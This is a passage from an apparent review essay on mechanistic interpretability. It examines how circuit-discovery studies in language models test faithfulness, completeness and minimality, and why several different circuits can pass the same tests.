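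The faithfulness test does not detect that the naive circuit leaves out the backup heads, because these heads contribute little while the name movers work. The naive circuit describes the intact model's main route well, but it wrongly implies that the behaviour would fail without the name movers.

The full circuit did better. When Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class, they judged all the differences to be small. But they set no threshold for "small", and one difference appears considerable in their appendix, where the full circuit's margin without the name movers is 2.11, about 1.3 below the model's. The appendix gives the circuit's margin with nothing removed as 2.62, though, while the main text implies 3.10, so the two sets of numbers may come from different runs.

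The choice of backup heads was also partly arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They took the eight heads outside the other classes that affected the margin by more than 2% after the name movers were removed. These heads don't all work the same way. Only four behave like name movers, while two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers the score for that name.

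A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers also searched for bad cases. They built $K$ one head at a time, each time choosing one with a large effect from a few picked at random. The worst of these sets made the full circuit differ from the model by 3.09 nats, or 87% of the normal margin, and the naive circuit's worst cases were about as bad.

So the 26-head circuit also fails the strict version of the criterion. It predicts the effects of removals that a researcher would naturally try, such as removing a whole class of heads, but not those of the worst combinations, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit lacks in these cases.

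### A lenient test of minimality

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, with effects of at least 1% of the model's margin. Some passed easily. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 (head 10 in layer 8) lowered the circuit's margin from 1.01 to 0.24. Backup head 9.0 barely passed. When Wang and colleagues removed it after the name movers and the negative heads, the margin fell from 0.45 to 0.41.

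This is a weak requirement, because the researcher may choose the $K$ that makes a head look most important. The score also ignores the direction of the effect. Once the other two name movers are removed, removing name mover 9.6 as well raises the circuit's margin from 1.91 to 2.11. The head still counts as necessary, even though its effect in this test is the opposite of its supposed one.

A circuit that fails these tests can still support correct predictions. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name, "John", a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The 13-head circuit supports this prediction as well as the 26-head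 one does, because both contain the heads that detect repetition. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without a circuit.

### Four other meanings of "minimal"

Papers also call a circuit minimal in at least four other senses:

- No single part is removable: the circuit stops working if it loses any one of its parts.
- No group is removable: no smaller selection of the circuit's own parts works.
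- The circuit is the smallest possible: no other working circuit in the model has fewer parts, even one made of entirely different parts.
- Every part is necessary in the intact model: removing it damages the behaviour even with everything else running.

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B. Either head alone gives the full margin of 3, and so do both together. A circuit containing only A has no removable part and is as small as possible. But removing A from the intact model doesn't change the margin, because B still provides it. The same is true of B, so a researcher who kept only the heads that are necessary in the intact model would end up with an empty circuit.

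A slightly larger example distinguishes the remaining senses. Suppose B works only with a helper, H. The model also has a head P that always adds 2 to the margin and a head Q that always subtracts 2. A circuit counts as working if its margin is within 0.5 of the model's.

| Circuit | No single part removable | No group removable | Smallest possible | Every part necessary in the intact model | Complete |
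|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B, H | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A, P, Q | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A, B, H | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Nothing can be removed from the circuit of B and H, but A alone does the same job. In the third circuit, removing only P leaves a margin of 1 and removing only Q leaves a margin of 5, so neither can be removed on its own. Both can be removed together, which leaves a margin of exactly 3, but a method that tests one part at a time would keep them.

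Only the last circuit is complete, and it isn't minimal in any of the four senses. This is unavoidable when a model has two interchangeable routes, because a complete circuit must include both and still works if either one is removed. All four circuits in the table, however, pass the minimality test that Wang and colleagues proposed, which lets a researcher show that A matters by first removing B. Their version of minimality is weak partly because it has to be compatible with completeness.

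### Three neurons that suffice but aren't needed

Redundancy also appears in a model designed to be easy to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active in each layer may fire at any token. This restriction pushes neurons to specialise, so one might respond to loud sounds and another to the lesson at the end of a story.

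For 16 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues looked for a few neurons that could reproduce the model's prediction on their own. They set all other neurons to zero and divided the resulting probability of the predicted word by its probability in the full model. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a ratio of 0.95, and the median size was 12.

Comparing twelve neurons with a total of about 41,000 makes the circuits seem smaller than they are. At most 40 neurons fire at each token, so nearly all of the others would have been inactive anyway. The attention heads also kept running. Each circuit explains a single prediction, whereas the indirect-object circuit covers a family of sentences.

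Korznikov and colleagues then did the reverse and removed only the circuit. The table shows how much of the word's original probability remained for five of the prompts.

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| "mirror" | 3 | 91% |
| "treasure" | 12 | 61% |
| "eat" | 11 | 20% |
| "cry" | 15 | 1% |
| "table" | 19 | 1% |

Three neurons are enough to produce "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but they are hardly necessary. Even after the circuit had grown to 20 neurons, removing all of them left 63% of the probability, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to redundant pathways. For "eat", removing the circuit left 20% of the probability, while removing 11 random neurons left almost 100%, so that circuit does matter.

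Some prompts have the opposite pattern. Removing three neurons cuts the probability of "cry" to a fifth or less, but it takes 15 to reproduce the prediction. A researcher asking which neurons the model needs would therefore report a shorter list for "cry" than one asking which neurons are enough, but a longer list for "mirror".

Korznikov and colleagues call the remaining share "completeness", with zero as the ideal. This measure is narrower than the original criterion because it covers only the case where $K$ is the entire circuit. It can expose a missing route, as it does for "mirror", but a good score doesn't rule out the kind of mixed-class failure that Wang and colleagues found.

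### Circuits in which any ten heads will do

Instead of leaving out interchangeable heads, a definition can require a circuit to contain them. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, define a $(K, \epsilon)$-minimum sufficient head circuit, in which $K$ is a number of heads and no longer a removed set. It is the smallest group of heads such that putting back any $K$ of them, after removing the whole group from the model, restores performance to at least

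$$S(B) + \epsilon\,[S(M) - S(B)].$$

$S(M)$ is the score of the intact model and $S(B)$ is the score of a damaged baseline. In the simpler example with interchangeable heads A and B, the circuit contains both heads when $K = 1$, because either one restores the behaviour.

Any group of exactly $K$ heads satisfies the literal formula, because putting them all back restores the intact model. The definition works only if the model also performs poorly without the group, a further property that Chowdhary and colleagues list. This requirement excludes the circuit containing only A, because B would still be running.

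They applied the idea to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$. One task was to tell correct sums, such as "1338 + 88 = 1426", from incorrect ones, such as "1338 + 88 = 2139". The score was the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer state, so it measures whether the state contains the answer but not whether the model would give it.

Removing the most important quarter of the layers lowered accuracy on sums from 0.99 to 0.55. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, ten heads count as "sufficient" if they recover a quarter of that loss, which raises accuracy only to 0.66. Guessing would give about 0.5.

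The search also cannot verify a claim as strong as "any ten heads". A group of 30 heads contains about 30 million different sets of ten, and the search samples only ten sets at each step. If the worst-performing set misses the threshold, the search discards that set; otherwise, it moves on to smaller sets. Chowdhary and colleagues argue mathematically that such sampling rarely misses many weak sets, but their argument assumes a clear gap between important and unimportant heads. The selected heads also varied across the search's 20 runs, so its output is better read as an estimate of which heads can contribute than as a unique smallest circuit.

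### Pruning and path patching at equal performance

Engineers have long used pruning, the removal of parts of a network, to reduce the compute needed to run it. Because this involves looking for a small set of parts that keeps the model working, pruning could also be a quick way to find circuits. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) compared pruning with path patching on five tasks in GPT-2 small.

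The standard pruning method in their comparison scores a head by its weights and activity. A head can be very active without doing anything specific to the task, so they also tried a contrastive version, which scores a head by how much its activity differs between clean and corrupted prompts. For each task, they took the smallest path-patching circuit that recovered at least 75% of the margin, or the best available if none did. They then took the smallest pruned circuit that matched it.

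The path-patching circuits were at least 48% smaller than those from standard pruning and at least 4% smaller than those from contrastive pruning. The difference was greatest for prompts like "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "she". Path patching recovered about 75% of the margin with 5 heads. To recover the same share, contrastive pruning needed 38 heads, including the 5 found by path patching, and standard pruning needed 87.

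Comparing circuits by size requires matching their performance. When Andersen and colleagues instead stopped standard pruning at a sharp drop in performance, it returned 9 heads for continuing a repeated sequence, while path patching returned 22. But the 9 heads recovered 49% of the margin and the 22 recovered 93%, so the sizes alone are weak evidence of which method is better.

Andersen and colleagues suggest that pruning returns larger circuits because it does not account for how heads interact, while path patching traces the connections between them. The explanation is reasonable, but their contrastive version came within 4% on one task without tracing any connections.

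A path-patching circuit can also be smaller than a pruned circuit without being minimal. For the pronoun task in GPT-2 Large, path patching returned 73 heads that recovered 74% of the margin. When Andersen and colleagues pruned the model first and ran path patching on the remaining heads, they got 23 heads that recovered 80%. By their figures, all 23 were among the original 73. Removing the other 50 heads together would therefore bring the larger circuit closer to the model's full margin.

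### Training a model until every subset can be tested

To be certain that no group of parts can be removed, one must test every subset or prove that some tests are unnecessary. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test quickly, but one with 400 edges has $2^{400}$, too many to test. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, avoids this problem by training the model to do the task through fewer edges.

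The method starts with all edges open and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how important each remaining edge is for the behaviour.
2. Cut the least important 30%, replacing what they transmit with the signal from a corrupted prompt.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of added weights, until the reduced circuit's predictions resemble those of the original model.
4. Check the result on new examples. If accuracy on the task has fallen by more than 0.05, or the model has become over 5% worse at predicting ordinary text (measured by perplexity), undo the round and try a smaller cut.

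Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models. The circuits were smaller than those from the strongest method without training in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times as large on average, so the reduction came mainly from changing the weights, not from a better search.

Nineteen of the resulting circuits had 13 edges or fewer, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each. Eleven had no smaller subset that worked. Seven of the other eight had one to three unnecessary edges. The last still had 12 edges after repeated rounds of cutting, although 3 of them were enough. Senthil Kumar suggests that the procedure can stop too early because accuracy stays flat over many cuts and then falls sharply.

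Senthil Kumar calls the eleven circuits "exactly minimal", which is correct in the sense that no group can be removed. But they may not be the smallest possible, because the exhaustive test covers only the edges that survived the earlier cuts, and a smaller circuit could exist among the discarded ones.

The circuits were also small enough to test every pair of edges. Every circuit tested this way, including those with only three edges, had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. In larger circuits, removing a single edge often had little effect. In the largest circuit for completing Python documentation, removing any one edge lowered accuracy by less than 0.05, although removing the whole circuit for that task typically lowered it from 1.00 to 0. A researcher who tested only single edges might have dismissed all of them as unnecessary.

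### Whose circuit is it?

The small circuit comes from the trained model, so it may not explain how the original model works. Senthil Kumar offers several kinds of evidence that the two models are close. The trained circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. A circuit selected in the original model by the same rule contained a median of 100% of the small circuit's edges, while a random set with as many edges as the original model's circuit contained 8%. In 10 of the 11 cases that allowed a comparison, the small circuit also predicted the original model's mistakes better than an equally small circuit found without training.

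This evidence supports the claim that the small circuit uses edges that were already important, but it doesn't show that those edges were sufficient before the adapter was trained. If the original model could do the task through those edges alone, the search without training should often have found circuits just as small, and it rarely did. The adapter probably moved work from other edges into the remaining ones. The edge count also leaves out the computation inside each component and in the adapter, so a circuit with three edges may still be complicated.

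The indirect-object task is the best test of this objection, because Wang and colleagues had already described the mechanism. Condensation returned 24 heads in GPT-2 small, 17 of them among the published 26. Those 17 included all three name movers but only five of the eight backup name movers. The comparable search without training needed 61 heads, including 25 of the published ones and 36 with no known role. The condensed circuit is therefore easier to read, but it omits nine published heads. Senthil Kumar describes it as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction.

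In another experiment, Senthil Kumar took the signal that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to carry, swapped it between two prompts, and checked whether the answer changed as the published account predicts. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases for the trained, condensed circuit, but in only 65% for the unmodified GPT-2 small. Senthil Kumar presents this as evidence that condensation isolates the known mechanism. But it also means that the condensed circuit fits the published account more closely than GPT-2 small does, so someone who studied only the circuit would overestimate how well the account describes the original model.

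Condensation can show that a small set of existing connections can support the behaviour after a limited change to the weights. As an account of the original model, the small circuit is better treated as a hypothesis, which a researcher can test by intervening on the same heads with the original weights. A particular risk is that the circuit omits backup heads, because a ranking of edges may place them low and the model may work without them after training.

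### The smallest mechanism for the task

Training a model from scratch can produce an even smaller mechanism. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the task to bare symbols. The input is two names with one of them repeated at the end, as in "John Mary John", and the model has to output the name that appears once. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs.

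A model with one layer, one attention head and no MLPs failed, giving each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads, it got every input right. The two heads work in parallel, so neither can use the other's output.

The first head attends to the two opening names and writes roughly their sum. The second attends mostly to the repeated name at the end and, on average, to the opening name that isn't repeated, and what it writes is closest to the correct name minus the wrong one. If $c$ is the direction of the correct name and $w$ that of the wrong one, the two outputs add up to

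$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c.$$

The wrong name cancels out. In practice the division of labour is less exact, because the second head also writes some of the sum.

Two heads are therefore enough for this version of the task, though one was not. But GPT-2 small uses a different mechanism, with several steps that depend on one another. A search for the smallest mechanism that could solve the task would not have revealed the one GPT-2 small uses.

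Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because the same components serve many tasks. This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues found that most of the name-writing heads also help to continue repeated sequences of random words. But the comparison with the two-head model doesn't test this explanation, because the two models differ in much more than the number of tasks they learned. Every round of the small model's training included all 60 inputs, and the names were always in the same three positions. When Adhikari trained the same design without information about word positions, its accuracy fell to about 70%. GPT-2 small has to find the names in ordinary sentences of varying length and wording, so some of its additional heads may be needed for this harder version of the task.

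## When several circuits pass the same tests

GPT-2 small and Adhikari's two-head model choose the right name by different mechanisms, but they are different networks. Researchers have also found several circuits within a single network that pass the same tests for the same behaviour. If this is common, passing the tests may not single out one explanation.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value fits the available evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to explanations of neural networks. A researcher first has to choose which experiments an explanation should predict, which explanations count as candidates, and how to measure prediction error. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. Collecting more data doesn't help when two candidates predict the same result for every chosen experiment.

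### Two copies of the same input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if at least one unit is 1. Y therefore always equals X.

The four candidate circuits are the empty circuit, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The usual faithfulness test sets every unit outside the circuit to 0 and compares the output with the full model's. With only A left, Y = X OR 0 = X, which is always right. The same is true of B, and {A, B} is the whole model, so all three have zero error. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1.

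Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B}, the only candidate that includes both working units, but gives no basis for choosing between {A} and {B}. Swapping the two units leaves the model unchanged, so any reason to prefer one would apply equally to the other.

Forcing a single unit to a fixed value separates the candidates:

| | Nothing forced | A forced to 0 | A forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
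| Full model | X | X | 1 |
| {A} | X | 0 | 1 |
| {B} | X | X | X |
| {A, B} | X | X | 1 |

The circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it predicts that forcing A changes nothing. Only {A, B} matches the model in every column. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reject both one-unit circuits.

The claim that A is sufficient is still true. {A} fails only as an account of everything that affects the output.

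As long as some candidate predicts every experiment perfectly, adding experiments can rule out perfect candidates but can't add any. But in this example the researcher knows which units to force. In a large model, two routes may be interchangeable on some prompts and not on others, and nobody knows in advance which intervention would distinguish them.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

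In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. The researchers tested each of its subnetworks on its own and found 85 that made no errors.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, requiring every neuron's activations to match the gate assigned to it. Circuits had about 536 such readings on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' internal steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Intervening on internal values therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

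When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

A working circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two, so many of the 85 may contain one another, and these numbers are not counts of independent mechanisms. It is also easier for several readings to fit this network than a language model, because two binary inputs give only four cases that could rule a reading out. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also only three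 neurons wide.

### What the low-overlap theorem assumes

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that language models generally contain several very different circuits for one task. They offer both a theorem and experiments. The theorem has four premises:

1. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and cutting an edge simply removes one of these additions. (The proof leaves out normalisation.)
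2. The full model's top answer leads every other answer by at least $\gamma$ logits, and reducing the model to a circuit changes no logit by more than $\delta$, where $\delta < \gamma/2$.
3. The effects of the edges on the logits add up approximately linearly.
4. There are two sets of edges that overlap very little and whose total effects on the logits differ by at most $\delta$ on every prompt.

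Both sets give the same answers as the full model. No logit moves by more than $\delta$, so the top answer can lose at most $\delta$ and a rival can gain at most $\delta$. If the top answer led by at least $\gamma$, it still leads by at least $\gamma - 2\delta$. For example, if the lead was 3 and no logit moves by more than 1, the same answer still wins by at least 1.

But the theorem's second premise is already that the circuits stay close to the full model, and its fourth is that two suitable low-overlap sets exist. The theorem therefore shows only what would follow if a model had such circuits.

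Chen and colleagues support the fourth premise with a counting argument. They divide the possible effects on the logits into boxes of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two must share a box. If one box contains enough circuits, some pair in it must have little overlap.

But sharing a box only means that two circuits are similar to each other. Two circuits that fail at the task in the same way also share a box, so the argument still needs the second premise to show that either circuit works.

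The proof's guarantee also fails when there are many prompts. The proof treats each head or MLP as one removable part, which gives 156 parts in GPT-2 small and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Its upper limit on the number of boxes at least doubles with every prompt. With 156 prompts or more, that limit is at least as large as the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that any two share a box. Some may still share one, since similar prompts produce similar effects and dividing the model more finely would give more circuits, but this has to be tested by experiment.

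The third premise is doubtful for circuits that leave out most of a model. Backups, counterweights and the other interactions between heads all violate it.

### Two circuits with 4% overlap

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that does the indirect-object task when every edge outside it transmits zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The same procedure gave overlaps of 5% to 11% on other common tasks.

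Chen and colleagues report that the circuits overlap substantially more in their heads and MLPs than in their edges, which they attribute to a search that penalises extra edges but not extra components. The result is therefore strong evidence against a unique set of edges, but weaker evidence against a particular list of heads.

Chen and colleagues also argue that such circuits, unlike backup heads, are active together in normal use, but their own removal test gives reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. In the OR example, by contrast, B can still do the task alone after A is removed. The drop in accuracy suggests that either the 96 shared edges matter to both circuits or what remains of the model interferes with the second one. The search also favoured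 circuits whose removal breaks the task, so it may have missed pairs that work like A and B.

The few edges that all the circuits share seem to matter. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, the circuits averaged 929 edges, and only 11 edges were common to all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and the 11 edges alone are over 90% accurate.

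### A right answer from a head that opposes it

Chen and colleagues reduced these 11 edges to three, which still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The three edges form a short route from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of L10H7, and then to the output.

In the intact model, L10H7 attends mainly to "Mary", the correct name, and is one of the heads that lower its score, so its presence in a circuit that gets the answer right is surprising. The circuit's wiring may explain why it helps. The circuit has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so the head must attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it attends to will lower "John" more.

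If this is right, the three-edge circuit counts names to reach the same answer as GPT-2 small, and uses a head that normally makes that answer less likely. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence of the same mechanism, especially when the test only measures which of two names has the higher score.

The evidence on whether the task needs these three edges is mixed. Removing them from other circuits lowered accuracy to 52% on average, and searches that excluded them never found a circuit above 80%. Chen and colleagues then split the prompts by the order of the opening names and found good circuits without the three edges for each order. But fixing the order makes the task easier, because the right name is then always in the same place and a circuit could succeed by tracking position and ignoring which name is repeated.

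In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Cutting one edge already interrupts the route, so the drop must come from something else these edges do.

A more demanding test made the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran another search method with two different goals. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6% when the method only had to preserve the right answer, and 34% when it had to preserve the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The OR example suggests this would happen, since fewer circuits can pass a stricter test.

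### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Different edges may also carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model is given a sequence of random words, then the first few words again, and has to supply the word that came next in the original sequence. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They ran three searches for each of five Pythia models in each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mix), which gave 75 circuits.

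The results initially suggested that the models used different circuits for rare and common words. Two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 39% to 80%, depending on the model, and circuits from different bands overlapped by one to three percentage points less. The difference was small but statistically reliable.

The edges unique to one band were not specialised for it. Adding them to a shared core improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as it did on their own band. Only 1% to 2% of these edges appeared in all three searches on the same band, so most of them look like noise from the search. Swapping internal states between bands also gave no sign of separate mechanisms.

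How much the circuits have in common depends on how many of them must contain an edge for it to count as shared. The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. The edges found in most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. This is probably because each search misses a few useful edges, and different searches miss different ones, so keeping only the edges found in every circuit discards too many useful ones.

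The tests could have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They first confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and their method then found differences in the circuits' structure and behaviour. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, although they didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

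The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues say this is because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. A second task, on subject-verb agreement, didn't show the same pattern.

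These findings don't contradict the discovery of low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search and mostly found variants of one circuit, whereas Chen and colleagues added a penalty for overlap between circuits. When Chen and colleagues used the same type of search as Bayat Makou and colleagues and changed only the order in which it considered the heads, the resulting circuits shared 174 edges out of 608 in total. The circuits from their 20 searches with the overlap penalty shared only 11 edges out of 7,382. The penalty can't fully explain the low overlap, though, because 20 searches of the same kind without it produced circuits that shared only 20 edges out of 6,560.

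### Circuits that don't behave alike

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) objects to the idea that different searches return different versions of one mechanism. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same model. The study ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, and 7,561 returned a circuit that met the study's threshold.

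The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 4%. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. They also behaved differently. Pairs of circuits agreed about 60% of the time, which is hardly more than chance would produce. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.)

This is good evidence that reasonable settings can produce circuits that aren't interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that equally good circuits use different mechanisms, because these circuits didn't all pass the same test. About 52% came from settings that scored a circuit by how much damage its removal caused, and only 12% from settings that scored sufficiency. A third of the circuits had just ten edges. In the copying study, nearly all the circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

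Differences in size also make the 4% hard to interpret. Mahale measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both circuits, and the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. If a ten-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit, their overlap is only 1%.

Mahale partly dealt with this by comparing circuits of equal size. In 27% of these pairs, the circuits differed in which layers mattered most, compared with 57% of all pairs. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure was 38%. Much, but not all, of the apparent conflict between early and late layers therefore comes from comparing small circuits with large ones.

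### Every subset of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied pretrained language models, using groups of neurons small enough to test completely, as in the XOR network. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question whose answer is Simba.

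Changing a chosen group of 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough, and sometimes just one. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that each changed the preferred answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's original margin was small. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the margin was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at some of the data.

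An unsure model may have more alternatives mostly because its answer is easier to change. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. Overturning a margin of 3.5 then takes four neurons, and the group contains three separate sets of four. Overturning a margin of 7.5 takes eight, and any two sets of eight must share at least four neurons. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects were roughly additive, as this example assumes.

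It is also unclear whether the alternative subsets carry the same information. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, by a median of 85% to 92% depending on the model. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the original answer, which different neurons could do in different ways.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons that passed several common checks. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had no such effect, and the result held on new questions. For 8 of the 10 questions, separate subsets could each produce at least half of the group's effect. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any of these questions,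 so the subsets weren't different ways of working out the answer.

### Nested circuits and competing circuits

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. A short route and the broad set that contains it usually don't meet this definition, because the route describes how a signal travels through certain heads, while the set describes how much a group of heads transmits together.

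Overlap scores can't distinguish this case from two circuits that have almost nothing in common. Take a three-head route inside a set of 79 heads, the size of the circuit that Gao and Gao tested in Qwen3-4B, and compare it with the two indirect-object circuits that Chen and colleagues found:

| Pair | Overlap | Share of the smaller circuit inside the larger |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads inside a set of 79 | 3.8% | 100% |
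| Circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges | 4.1% | 8.3% |

The OR example contains both relations. {A} is nested inside {A, B}, and the two are compatible because A can produce the output alone and the model also responds to B. {A} and {B} compete if each is claimed to be the only mechanism, and in that case both claims are wrong.

If path patching shows that a signal travels from one head to another along a short route in the intact model, finding a second circuit that passes the same tests doesn't undo that result. It does undermine the further claim that the behaviour depends on this route alone. A broad set of heads may contain several routes that work equally well, and a researcher may have found one of them first only because of how the search was set up. Lying inside a broad set isn't evidence for a short route, since a large enough set will contain many small groups of heads that do nothing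 together.

When two circuits do compete, removing them from the full model, first separately and then together, is more informative than comparing their faithfulness scores again, which won't decide between them. The same was true for serial and backup heads. If only one of the separate removals breaks the behaviour, the other circuit can do the task in isolation, but the model doesn't rely on it.

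## Choosing between parsimony and sufficiency in a report

A researcher who has measured both a short route and a broad set of heads must choose which to present as the circuit. Suppose a model has 1,152 heads, and its clean and corrupted margins differ by 4 nats. A route through three heads, with all other heads held fixed, recovers 45% of this difference. A set of 40 heads that includes those three recovers 92%, while a random set of 40 recovers 8%. A paper could truthfully say that three heads produce much of the behaviour or that 40 heads produce nearly all of it, but readers would picture quite different mechanisms.

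### The case for the small circuit

The main reason to report the three heads is that a researcher can check the whole account. Three heads have only seven non-empty subsets, so testing them all is quick, while forty heads have 780 pairs and about a trillion subsets. A reader can also follow a three-step route and think of a prompt on which it should fail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, defend simplicity on more general grounds. They use the philosophy of science to ask how people should choose between competing explanations of a network, and they count simplicity among the most important virtues because they think it is a sign of truth as well as a convenience. They rate circuit explanations highly for accuracy, only moderately for simplicity, and poorly for fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was written.

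Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a simpler explanation can be less accurate, and they recommend explanations that can't be made simpler without losing accuracy, or more accurate without becoming more complex. The three-head route and the 40-head set could both meet this standard, so the standard gives no reason to prefer the smaller one or the larger one.

It also matters how one measures simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures: the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Most circuit papers count entities, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weakest measure. It is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a complicated part counts the same as a trivial one.

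By the second measure, a set of 40 similar heads could be a shorter explanation than a route through three different ones. Picking out 40 heads from 1,152 takes about 247 bits of information, while picking out three takes about 28. But the three heads may each need their own description, whereas one sentence may cover all 40, such as "these heads attend to and copy labels whose examples match the query". If a simple rule also identifies the heads, the paper doesn't need to list them.

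The main objection to the small circuit is that it leaves out 55% of the effect, and its simplicity is no evidence about that part. The circuit may also be small because of the choice of model. Venkatesh suggests that researchers consider the design of the attention layers when choosing models to study, because some designs seem to give more compact circuits. Choosing those models would make circuits easier to find, but researchers who studied only those models would learn little about whether short routes are common.

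### The case for the sufficient set

An explanation that omits half of an effect can mislead even if everything in it is true. If a route accounts for 45% of the effect on average, it could account for about half on every prompt, or for 90% on half the prompts and nothing on the rest. In the second case, the model has another method that the explanation omits.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how a language model assembles a word from several tokens, contains a real case of this kind. In one early layer, restoring a single head closes 17% of the gap between two runs, and restoring two others together closes 7%. Restoring all three closes 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects. Restoring the layer's entire attention output closes 53%, with the remaining 14 points spread thinly over the other heads. Naming the three heads seems reasonable because they account for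 about three quarters of the layer's attention effect. But even the whole layer's attention leaves 47% of the gap open, so reporting only the "three quarters" would overstate how much the three heads explain.

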